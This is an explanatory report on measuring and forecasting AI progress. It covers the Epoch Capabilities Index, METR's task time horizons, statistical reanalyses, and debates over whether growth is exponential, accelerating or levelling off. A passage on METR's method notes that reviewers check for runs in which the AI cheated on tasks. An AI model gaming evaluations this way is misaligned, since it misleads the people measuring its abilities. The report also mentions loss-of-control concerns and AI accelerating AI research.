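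Epoch AI later ran a broader test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to June 2024, measured how well each predicted later scores, then added the next result and repeated the process. Over six months, the most accurate approach across the index and two other measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, and the paired lines had the benefit of hindsight about the split between the two groups.

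The index clearly accelerated in 2024, although the timing is uncertain. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the frontier from December 2021 to December 2025, which fit best with a break in April 2024. The index rose by about 8 points a year before the break (90% interval 6 to 11) and about 15 afterwards (13 to 18). The interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

That interval ends just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, which is odd if reasoning models caused the acceleration. The method may be responsible, because two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump, and the fit may bend earlier to compensate. When Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, it found a jump as well as a steeper slope.

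A break in a short, noisy series could also be a false alarm. Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, and their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. In the real data they found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of their twofold threshold. Results from newer systems make a false alarm less likely. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the record rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year.

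The same data can be used to test the trend against later scores. The trend line for 19 November 2026 was at 168, with a 90% interval of 165 to 174. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page now gives the best score as 173, while Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Both scores are inside the interval but near the top. At 14 points a year, they put the frontier four or five months ahead of the line.

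Part of this lead may come from refitting. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores whenever it adds systems or benchmarks, so a system's score can change even when the system hasn't. Since the September data, Claude Opus 4.5 has gone from 150 to 152 points and GPT-5.2 from 153 to 155, while Gemini 3 Pro has stayed at 153. The forecast was probably still too low, but by less than the raw difference in scores. Evaluating such a forecast properly would require refitting the old trend on the new scale.

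### What a point on the index means

A point has no everyday meaning. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies a system's odds of success by a fixed factor, but that factor depends on the benchmark's slope. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the mock AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 91%, which is a more than hundredfold increase in the odds. On FrontierMath, they scored about 1% and 27%, which is a roughly fortyfold increase.

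This makes it hard to say where a milestone belongs on the scale. A score of 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The frontier took less than 14 months to cover the first of those gaps and about 15 to cover the second. People who have used both models may have a sense of how large the gap between them is, but that sense is too vague to place a milestone.

Forecasters could test the highest-scoring systems on real work to see where they succeed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, did this with tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither of the top two systems on the index met the standard for an employee. A system that scores a few points higher might meet it. But if the missing skills are ones the benchmarks don't measure, no score on the index would indicate that a system meets the standard.

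Another option is to convert points into a time horizon, as Ho and colleagues did with their projection. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months.

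## How does METR measure AI by the length of tasks it can finish?

METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems, measures AI systems by their time horizons. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express the abilities of AI systems in human terms. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system completes half the time. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person two hours.

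Task length is a sensible measure because, as METR explained in its summary of the paper, AI agents often had the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together. In early 2025, the best systems almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but rarely succeeded on those that take people more than about four hours.

### Timing people and running the AI

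The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier. The tasks take people anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and are asked to work as fast as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. In version 1.1 of the benchmark, 29% of the tasks had too few successes or no valid times, so METR used an expert's value for those.

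The people doing the tasks start with little or no background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so METR thinks its human times probably overestimate how long professionals take to do similar work in their own jobs.

METR then connects the AI system to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps. After testing the setup on a small set of tasks, METR runs the system six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers check for runs in which the AI cheated. The process takes at least a week or two.

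### From successes and failures to a horizon

For each AI system $j$, METR fits a logistic curve to the chance $p_j(t)$ that it completes a task with human time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta_j\log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is higher for more capable systems, and $\beta_j$ measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. Because some tasks are close variants of each other, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as three.

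The log-odds are 0 at 50% and $\ln 4$ at 80%, so solving for $t$ gives the two horizons:

$$t_{50}=2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}\qquad t_{80}=2^{(\alpha_j-\ln 4)/\beta_j}$$

If time is measured in minutes, a made-up system with $\alpha=4.2$ and $\beta=0.6$ has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. It has a 95% chance of finishing a four-minute task and a 15% chance of finishing a 16-hour one.

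The same curve gives a 99% horizon of only 38 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It does report 80% horizons, whose trend is very similar to the 50% trend. (If every system had the same $\beta$, the two doubling times would be identical, because the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon.)

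### What a two-hour horizon means

The horizon measures task difficulty, expressed as the time a person would need, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work on its own. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An AI that ran for two hours could have been attempting a task that would take a person ten minutes or two days.

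METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The 50% is also an average over tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Trying again therefore helps less than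 it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. Six such attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time, but GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of these tasks.

### Three versions and their doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that trend continued, and if the results carried over to real software work, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take about 7.5 more doublings, which at seven months each would last until mid-2029.

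In January 2026, METR released a second version of the benchmark, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or its scoring was faulty, which brought the total from 170 to 228. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect. Three AI systems tested on the new tasks with both the old and new software got almost the same time horizons.

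*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third version in November 2026. Its new tasks, called TH2, include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which AI did much worse.

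| Version | Tasks | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Systems released | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 14 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| 1 | 170 | 14 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| 1 | 170 | 14 | Since 2024 | 109 days | |
| 1.1 | 228 | 31 | Since 2019 | 197 days | |
| 1.1 | 228 | 31 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| 1.1 | 228 | 31 | Since 2024 | 89 days | |
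| November 2026 | | | Recent systems | About 110 days (3.6 months) | |

The version 1 rows include systems measured up to November 2025. The 197-day figure for version 1.1 uses the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

Changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look faster. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR describes the result as 20% faster progress, but the doubling time fell by about 20%, which means about 26% more doublings per year. The steeper trend fits Costa's finding that the same systems are further apart on the newer version of the tasks.

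METR points out that 131 days is inside the old confidence interval, but this is only slightly reassuring because the interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks were in both versions. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

The choice of starting year matters even more than the version. Within version 1.1, the doubling time is 197 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If the horizon doubles every 131 days from there, it reaches a month in September 2027. If it doubles every 89 days, it reaches a month in February 2027.

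The newest systems can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and the length of these tasks doubles every 3.6 months, according to reporting by The Information. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites this reporting and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the systems. If a work week is 40 hours, a month of work is about two doublings away. Counting from November 2026, the trend would reach that length around July 2027, two years earlier than the original calculation.

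With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold each year. This doubling time is close to the four months implied by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two measures cover many of the same AI systems and both include programming, so their agreement is only partly independent evidence.

### Why the longest tasks cause trouble

A horizon has no maximum, but the length of the benchmark's longest tasks limits which horizons it can measure reliably. A reliable estimate needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including ones that the system usually fails. Version 1.1 of the benchmark had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

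By February 2026, too few tasks were hard enough to measure Claude Opus 4.6's horizon precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, horizons would take almost 16 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, says not to take the 12 hours literally. She notes that of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, four of them reliably. Since it always failed just five, the data put only a loose upper limit on its horizon.

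Adding tasks makes the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate in version 1 to 2.3 times in version 1.1. But AI systems improved faster than METR could add tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. The results were consistent with the existing trend, but without an upper limit, METR couldn't tell whether the model was far ahead of it.

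A horizon of 40 hours is well beyond that 16-hour limit, so METR needed the TH2 tasks to measure it. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive, since four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work and four at a month-long task take 668, before allowing for people who give up. For tasks without reliable human times, METR has relied on experts' estimates or on how long the task took someone during quality testing. An expert's guess about a month-long project could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which at the current pace is 3.6 months of progress.

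### How much errors in human times matter

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

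If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. Correcting the error would still delay the forecast date for a month-long horizon by one doubling time.

METR ignores people's failed attempts, which has a similar effect. People who fail would often have needed more time than those who succeed, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter. Including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

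An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, but couldn't test this without more data. Suppose that with each sixteenfold increase in measured task length, the people doing the tasks become twice as fast relative to a typical professional. The time a typical professional needs would then increase 32-fold, which is five doublings instead of four, so the real doubling time would be 20% shorter than measured. If METR's experts tend to overestimate how long the longest tasks take, the real doubling time would instead be longer than measured.

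### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. Their simpler model replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

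The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining simpler ones, and its steepness can vary but it can never fall. If $f$ is a straight line, the formula is the same as METR's with one slope for all systems. METR had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each system. Sharing one spline across all 26 systems provides much more data for fitting the curve.

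Two tasks can take people equally long and still differ in difficulty, and the second model allows for this. It gives task $i$, with human time $T_i$, its own difficulty:

$$\theta_i=f(\log_2 T_i)+\xi_{F(i)}+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi_{F(i)}$ adjusts for the task's family and $\varepsilon_i$ for the task itself. The log-odds of success are $\alpha_j-\beta\theta_i$, so this is an item-response model like those behind the Epoch index, with human time added as a predictor of difficulty. The model also accounts for repeated runs tending to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian find a horizon by averaging the chance of success over all the difficulties that a task of a given length might have.

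The reanalysis compared two new models with the single-slope version of METR's formula, which had already done better than METR's original on 11 of 12 measures. It split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both new models did better than the single-slope version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the three curves were almost the same, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the longest horizons in version 1.1.

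The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 25-minute task in this set is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

As an invented example of how large the difference could be, suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, but only 0.2 units between 2 and 30 minutes, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 1.8.

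| Change in horizon | Doublings | Extra ability needed | Increase in the odds on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 3.3 | 0.7 units | × 1.5 |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 units | × 7 |

In version 1.1, the two GPT-4 systems from 2023 have horizons of about three and a half minutes, inside the flat stretch, and GPT-4o is at about five. In that stretch, small differences in ability change the horizon a lot, and some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. A doubling time measured since 2023 therefore starts where horizons are least informative.

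METR's published horizons may measure a system's ability better than they measure the length of tasks it can finish. The second model also gives each system an ability score, $\alpha_j$, that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into human time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, and the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$), more closely than the second model's own horizons did. METR's straight line runs through the flat stretch, and each system's results on the other tasks keep its estimated horizon in line with its overall ability. The steady rise on METR's chart could therefore be real even if some of the labels in minutes are wrong.

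Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend. Neither their models nor METR's use release dates to estimate horizons, so the models don't force horizons to grow exponentially over time. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that the tasks represent the work people care about, that a single number can describe a system's ability, and that METR measured human times well. Their study therefore can't resolve doubts about any of these assumptions.

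On METR's software tasks, how long a task takes humans is a good predictor of its difficulty for AI overall. But when METR tried the same approach on questions about videos, human time had little to do with whether the AI succeeded. Alongside the horizons, Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing the fitted difficulty curve and each system's chance of success at fixed lengths such as 15 minutes or 4 hours. Both would show where difficulty stays flat as tasks get longer, which the usual chart hides.

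They also warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond the 30 hours covered by version 1.1, and forecasts of month-long tasks depend on that range. If ability keeps rising at its current pace and difficulty keeps its usual relation to length, the horizon would take a little over seven months to grow from 40 hours to 167. The same growth would take about six weeks if the curve were only a fifth as steep over that range, or 15 months if it were twice as steep.

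## Is the trend exponential, faster than exponential, or levelling off?

A straight line on METR's chart means that the time horizon doubles in equal periods. Some forecasters expect the line to bend upwards as each doubling takes less time than the one before, and others expect it to flatten. The choice makes little difference for the next few months and a large one after that. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the three shapes give these waiting times (the 400-hour ceiling is invented):

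| Shape | Until a working month (167 hours) | Until a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7 months | 20 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 7 months | 16 months |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 400 hours | 9 months | Never |

The shape of the trend also depends on the measure. Time horizons have grown exponentially while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a roughly straight line since 2024, although both cover many of the same systems. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no AI measure has such a scale. This seems right about AI in general, but a forecaster who only wants to know when AI will reach a month-long time horizon can extrapolate from past time horizons.

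### The faster doubling since 2024

METR fitted exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to the time horizons of systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, though, horizons doubled every 197 days over the whole period and every 89 days from 2024 on. The faster growth could be a lasting shift to a steeper exponential, a temporary boost or the start of a continuing acceleration.

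Part of the difference comes from the choice of starting point. The horizon grew only from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, so a line that begins in 2024 starts at the end of a slow period. But later models did more than catch up with the old trend; they exceeded it by a widening margin. Doubling every 197 days from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes gives about two hours for November 2025 and seven hours for November 2026, while the measured horizons were 5.3 hours and about 40 hours.

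The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes probably explains little of the speed-up, because METR's published horizons still track overall ability closely. A more likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for getting the right result. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures it tested, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found no clear acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives systems no external tools and resembles recent training less. That pattern is consistent with reinforcement learning being the cause, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

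Kwa and colleagues had already warned that this kind of training might be a one-time boost, with growth slowing once developers had made the easy gains. A developer can multiply spending on reinforcement learning many times while it is a small part of the budget, but not once it is a large part. If horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months after November 2025, they would have reached about 17 hours by November 2026. Cotra similarly calculated somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. Since the frontier reached about 40 hours in November 2026, the boost (if it is one) probably lasted through much of that year.

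Even a temporary speed-up would bring every later milestone forward. In two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would grow as much as in four years of doubling every seven months, the old pace. If growth then returned to the old pace, later milestones would still arrive two years earlier than under the old trend.

The horizon data don't show whether growth is still speeding up. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the horizon went from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 3.7 months. Over the next year it rose to about 40 hours, doubling every 4.1 months. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the horizon would have been roughly 130 hours by November 2026. However, METR used new tasks for the latest figures, and it couldn't put an upper limit on the ability of Claude Mythos 5 in June, so the horizon may have passed 40 hours months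 before November.

Other evidence from late 2026 points to acceleration. Even after allowing for rescaling, the record on Epoch AI's index has risen at more than 20 points a year since June, compared with the earlier trend of 14. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. The assessment is meaningful evidence, but it covers one company over one year, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

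### The AI 2027 curve

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI 2027 team also built a model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In one version of the model, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic extrapolated the trend in METR's 80% time horizons. They gave 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, and about as much to an exponential.

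To turn this description into a formula, let $T_0$ be the length of the first doubling and $a$ the fraction by which each later one shrinks. The doublings last $T_0$, $T_0(1-a)$, $T_0(1-a)^2$ and so on. Adding up the first $n$ of them gives

$$t=T_0\,\frac{1-(1-a)^n}{a}$$

Solving for the number of doublings completed by time $t$:

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-at/T_0)}{\ln(1-a)}$$

The horizon after $n$ doublings is $H_0\,2^n$, so

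$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{at}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-a)}$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at $t=T_0/a$. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes, a doubling time of 4.5 months and $a=0.1$. The exponent is then −6.58, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months because each takes 10% less time than the last.

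| Months from the start | Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The starting horizon $H_0$ doesn't appear in $T_0/a$, so a system with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day, as the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A Reddit user had rerun the whole model starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder.

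In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others on the AI 2027 team give a good answer to the nanosecond example. They link the doubling time to how capable systems already are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to the right. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon, it would be about three years at a one-millisecond horizon, and a system starting there would take about 26 years to reach 15 minutes.

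The date of infinity is still just as sensitive to the other two inputs, the length of the first doubling and how much shorter each doubling is than the last. The model's 80% interval for the first doubling ran from 2.5 to 9 months, which puts infinity 25 to 90 months away. The original model set the shrinkage at exactly 10%, with no uncertainty, and titotal objected to this in particular. The team later settled on a median of 8%, which moves infinity from 45 months away to 56.

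The choice of milestone also matters less if each doubling takes less time than the last. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months, and Lifland thought about 10 years. The exponential in the table reaches Lifland's threshold 28 months after Jurkovic's, while the accelerating curve reaches it less than eight months after. People who disagree widely about what a superhuman coder requires can therefore forecast similar dates if they both use the accelerating curve.

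### Why horizons might accelerate

The AI 2027 team's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts from a hypothetical AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length. Such a system would meet the required success rate however long the task, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective computing power, growth has to be faster than exponential at some point.

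titotal thought an infinite horizon made no sense, since it would mean completing tasks that take a person forever. The team replied that the horizon is relative to humans: a system with an infinite horizon "simply" has to do everything people can do, at the required success rate and speed. On that definition the idea is coherent. It is less clear that a very capable system would meet it, because its success rate could keep slipping as tasks get longer.

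To explore this, Lifland imagined human coders running 100 times faster. If they could make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and recognise a success, a 2% chance per attempt would give an 87% chance overall, above the 80% needed. But repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, as METR's AI runs do. If the coders lacked some idea the task required, 100 attempts might be no more likely to succeed than one.

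Another argument is that long tasks depend more on general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. Improving those skills should help with many long tasks at once.

The original model description similarly claimed that going from one month to two is easier than going from one day to two. A working month is about 4.4 doublings of a working day, so on the 10% curve the later doubling takes 63% as long as the earlier one. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, because short tasks have far more tutorials and worked examples. An amateur following tutorials might manage a week-long job, but a year-long one usually needs somebody with years of experience.

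Neither side had measurements of how difficult such long tasks are for AI. Lifland's intuition, based on his coding work, was that substantial acceleration would start at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he found that the 10% curve accelerated too much at short horizons compared with long ones. If he is right, we can learn little about the acceleration from the horizons measured up to 2025, since they were all shorter than a day.

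The team dropped its original argument that progress was accelerating because developers were releasing systems sooner after training them. titotal showed that this is evidence against acceleration, because shorter delays make progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it really was. If a developer finishes two systems 14 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only eight months apart.

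Early results were also a poor test of the curve. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, a commenter noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, while AI 2027's published chart showed four hours for the end of the year. The charted curve didn't come from the timeline model, though, and the team later found a bug that made it rise too quickly in 2025. The 10% formula, counted from April 2025, gives 28 minutes for August. An exponential with the same initial doubling time gives the same figure, because the two curves barely differ until after the first doubling.

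### Two curves with the same past

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. One was the AI 2027 formula with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.3855 years and a shrinkage of 8.38%. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", also grows faster than an exponential but has no date at which it becomes infinite. Both have three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030, the AI 2027 formula gives an infinite horizon and quadexp gives one of a few months.

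titotal thought METR was right to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential to only 11 systems. Even the simpler version of the full AI 2027 model had about nine parameters. The AI 2027 team agreed that many curves fit the past and said it would happily have published that part of the critique itself. It also accepted that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for its own curve, and said it relied mostly on the conceptual arguments.

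Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. Fixing one bug in how the model handled AI speeding up research accounted for nine months of that shift. The curve's shape is a separate question from the rest of the model, and the team came to think it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than 45% of the weight. But the case for acceleration rests on arguments about tasks nobody had yet tested.

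### The case for levelling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued from the same measurements that a plateau was at least as plausible. They fitted a logistic curve directly to the 50% horizons of the 15 systems that METR counted as the frontier, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, whereas METR had put any inflection far in the future.

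They also proposed a reason for the slowdown. In their model, a system's horizon $h$ depends on two technologies, the base language model and reasoning:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ and $r$ are logistic curves for the base model and for reasoning, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their sizes. For systems without reasoning, $r$ is zero. The fitted inflection dates were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, improvement in base models was slowing just as reasoning arrived, and the gains from reasoning made overall growth look like one long exponential. The horizon would level off unless there was another breakthrough. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and fell below it afterwards.

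The paper also contains a theorem about products of logistic curves. Take $k$ technologies with evenly spaced inflection points:

$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(x-i\alpha),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad \alpha\ge 2$$

Before time zero, $f$ grows roughly like $e^{kx}$. Between the first and last inflection points it is roughly

$$f(x)\approx\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k-\frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

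After the last one it stays between ¼ and 1. The growth rates show why. Each logistic curve grows at a rate of about 1 long before its inflection and about 0 long afterwards. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so three technologies together grow at a rate of about 3, then 2, then 1, then 0.

The theorem can't explain the faster doubling that METR measured after 2024, because the growth rate of a product of this kind can only fall. The fitted model can, because it includes a feature that the theorem leaves out, in which reasoning contributes nothing at first and then multiplies the horizon by a growing amount.

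Ge and colleagues tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them, and their two-part model has more parameters than METR's line. They said that the assumption that the technologies multiply still needs validation, and that real progress has more than two components. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible, and mainly wanted to show that forecasts of it were fragile.

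### Fitting minutes or their logarithms

Ge and colleagues reached the opposite answer from METR largely because they measured errors differently. METR minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a two-minute horizon as for a two-hour one. For their simple logistic curve, Ge and colleagues minimised the squared errors in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counts the same whatever the horizon's length.

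Their curve can be reconstructed from its inflection point in June 2025, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July, so the ceiling must be around 210 minutes. A logistic curve with that ceiling and inflection date, drawn through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, comes within 15 minutes of the measured horizon for each of the four later systems. Extended back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds, but METR measured 5.4 minutes.

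The curve is off by a factor of about 80 for GPT-4, but that is only 5.3 minutes. Its error for Grok 4 is 12%, or 13 minutes, which adds about six times as much to the squared error. When the curve is fitted in minutes, the last few systems therefore determine its shape almost entirely. Their horizons rose by roughly equal amounts per month during 2025, and a nearly straight stretch looks like the middle of an S-curve.

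| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The typical errors are the square roots of Ge and colleagues' figures. Their simple logistic curve has a much smaller error than the others, but it is also the only one in the table whose parameters they chose to minimise this error. METR fitted logarithms, and the models with two technologies were designed to predict success on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

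Logarithms suit these measurements better because the uncertainty grows with the size of the measurement. METR's 95% interval was 28 to 94 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 110 to 1,268 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A ten-minute error that is negligible for Opus 4.5 would be enormous for GPT-4. But using logarithms also gives the oldest systems as much influence as newer ones, even though their horizons of a few seconds come from a different set of very short tasks, so the AI 2027 team gives those early points less weight.

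### The plateau and later measurements

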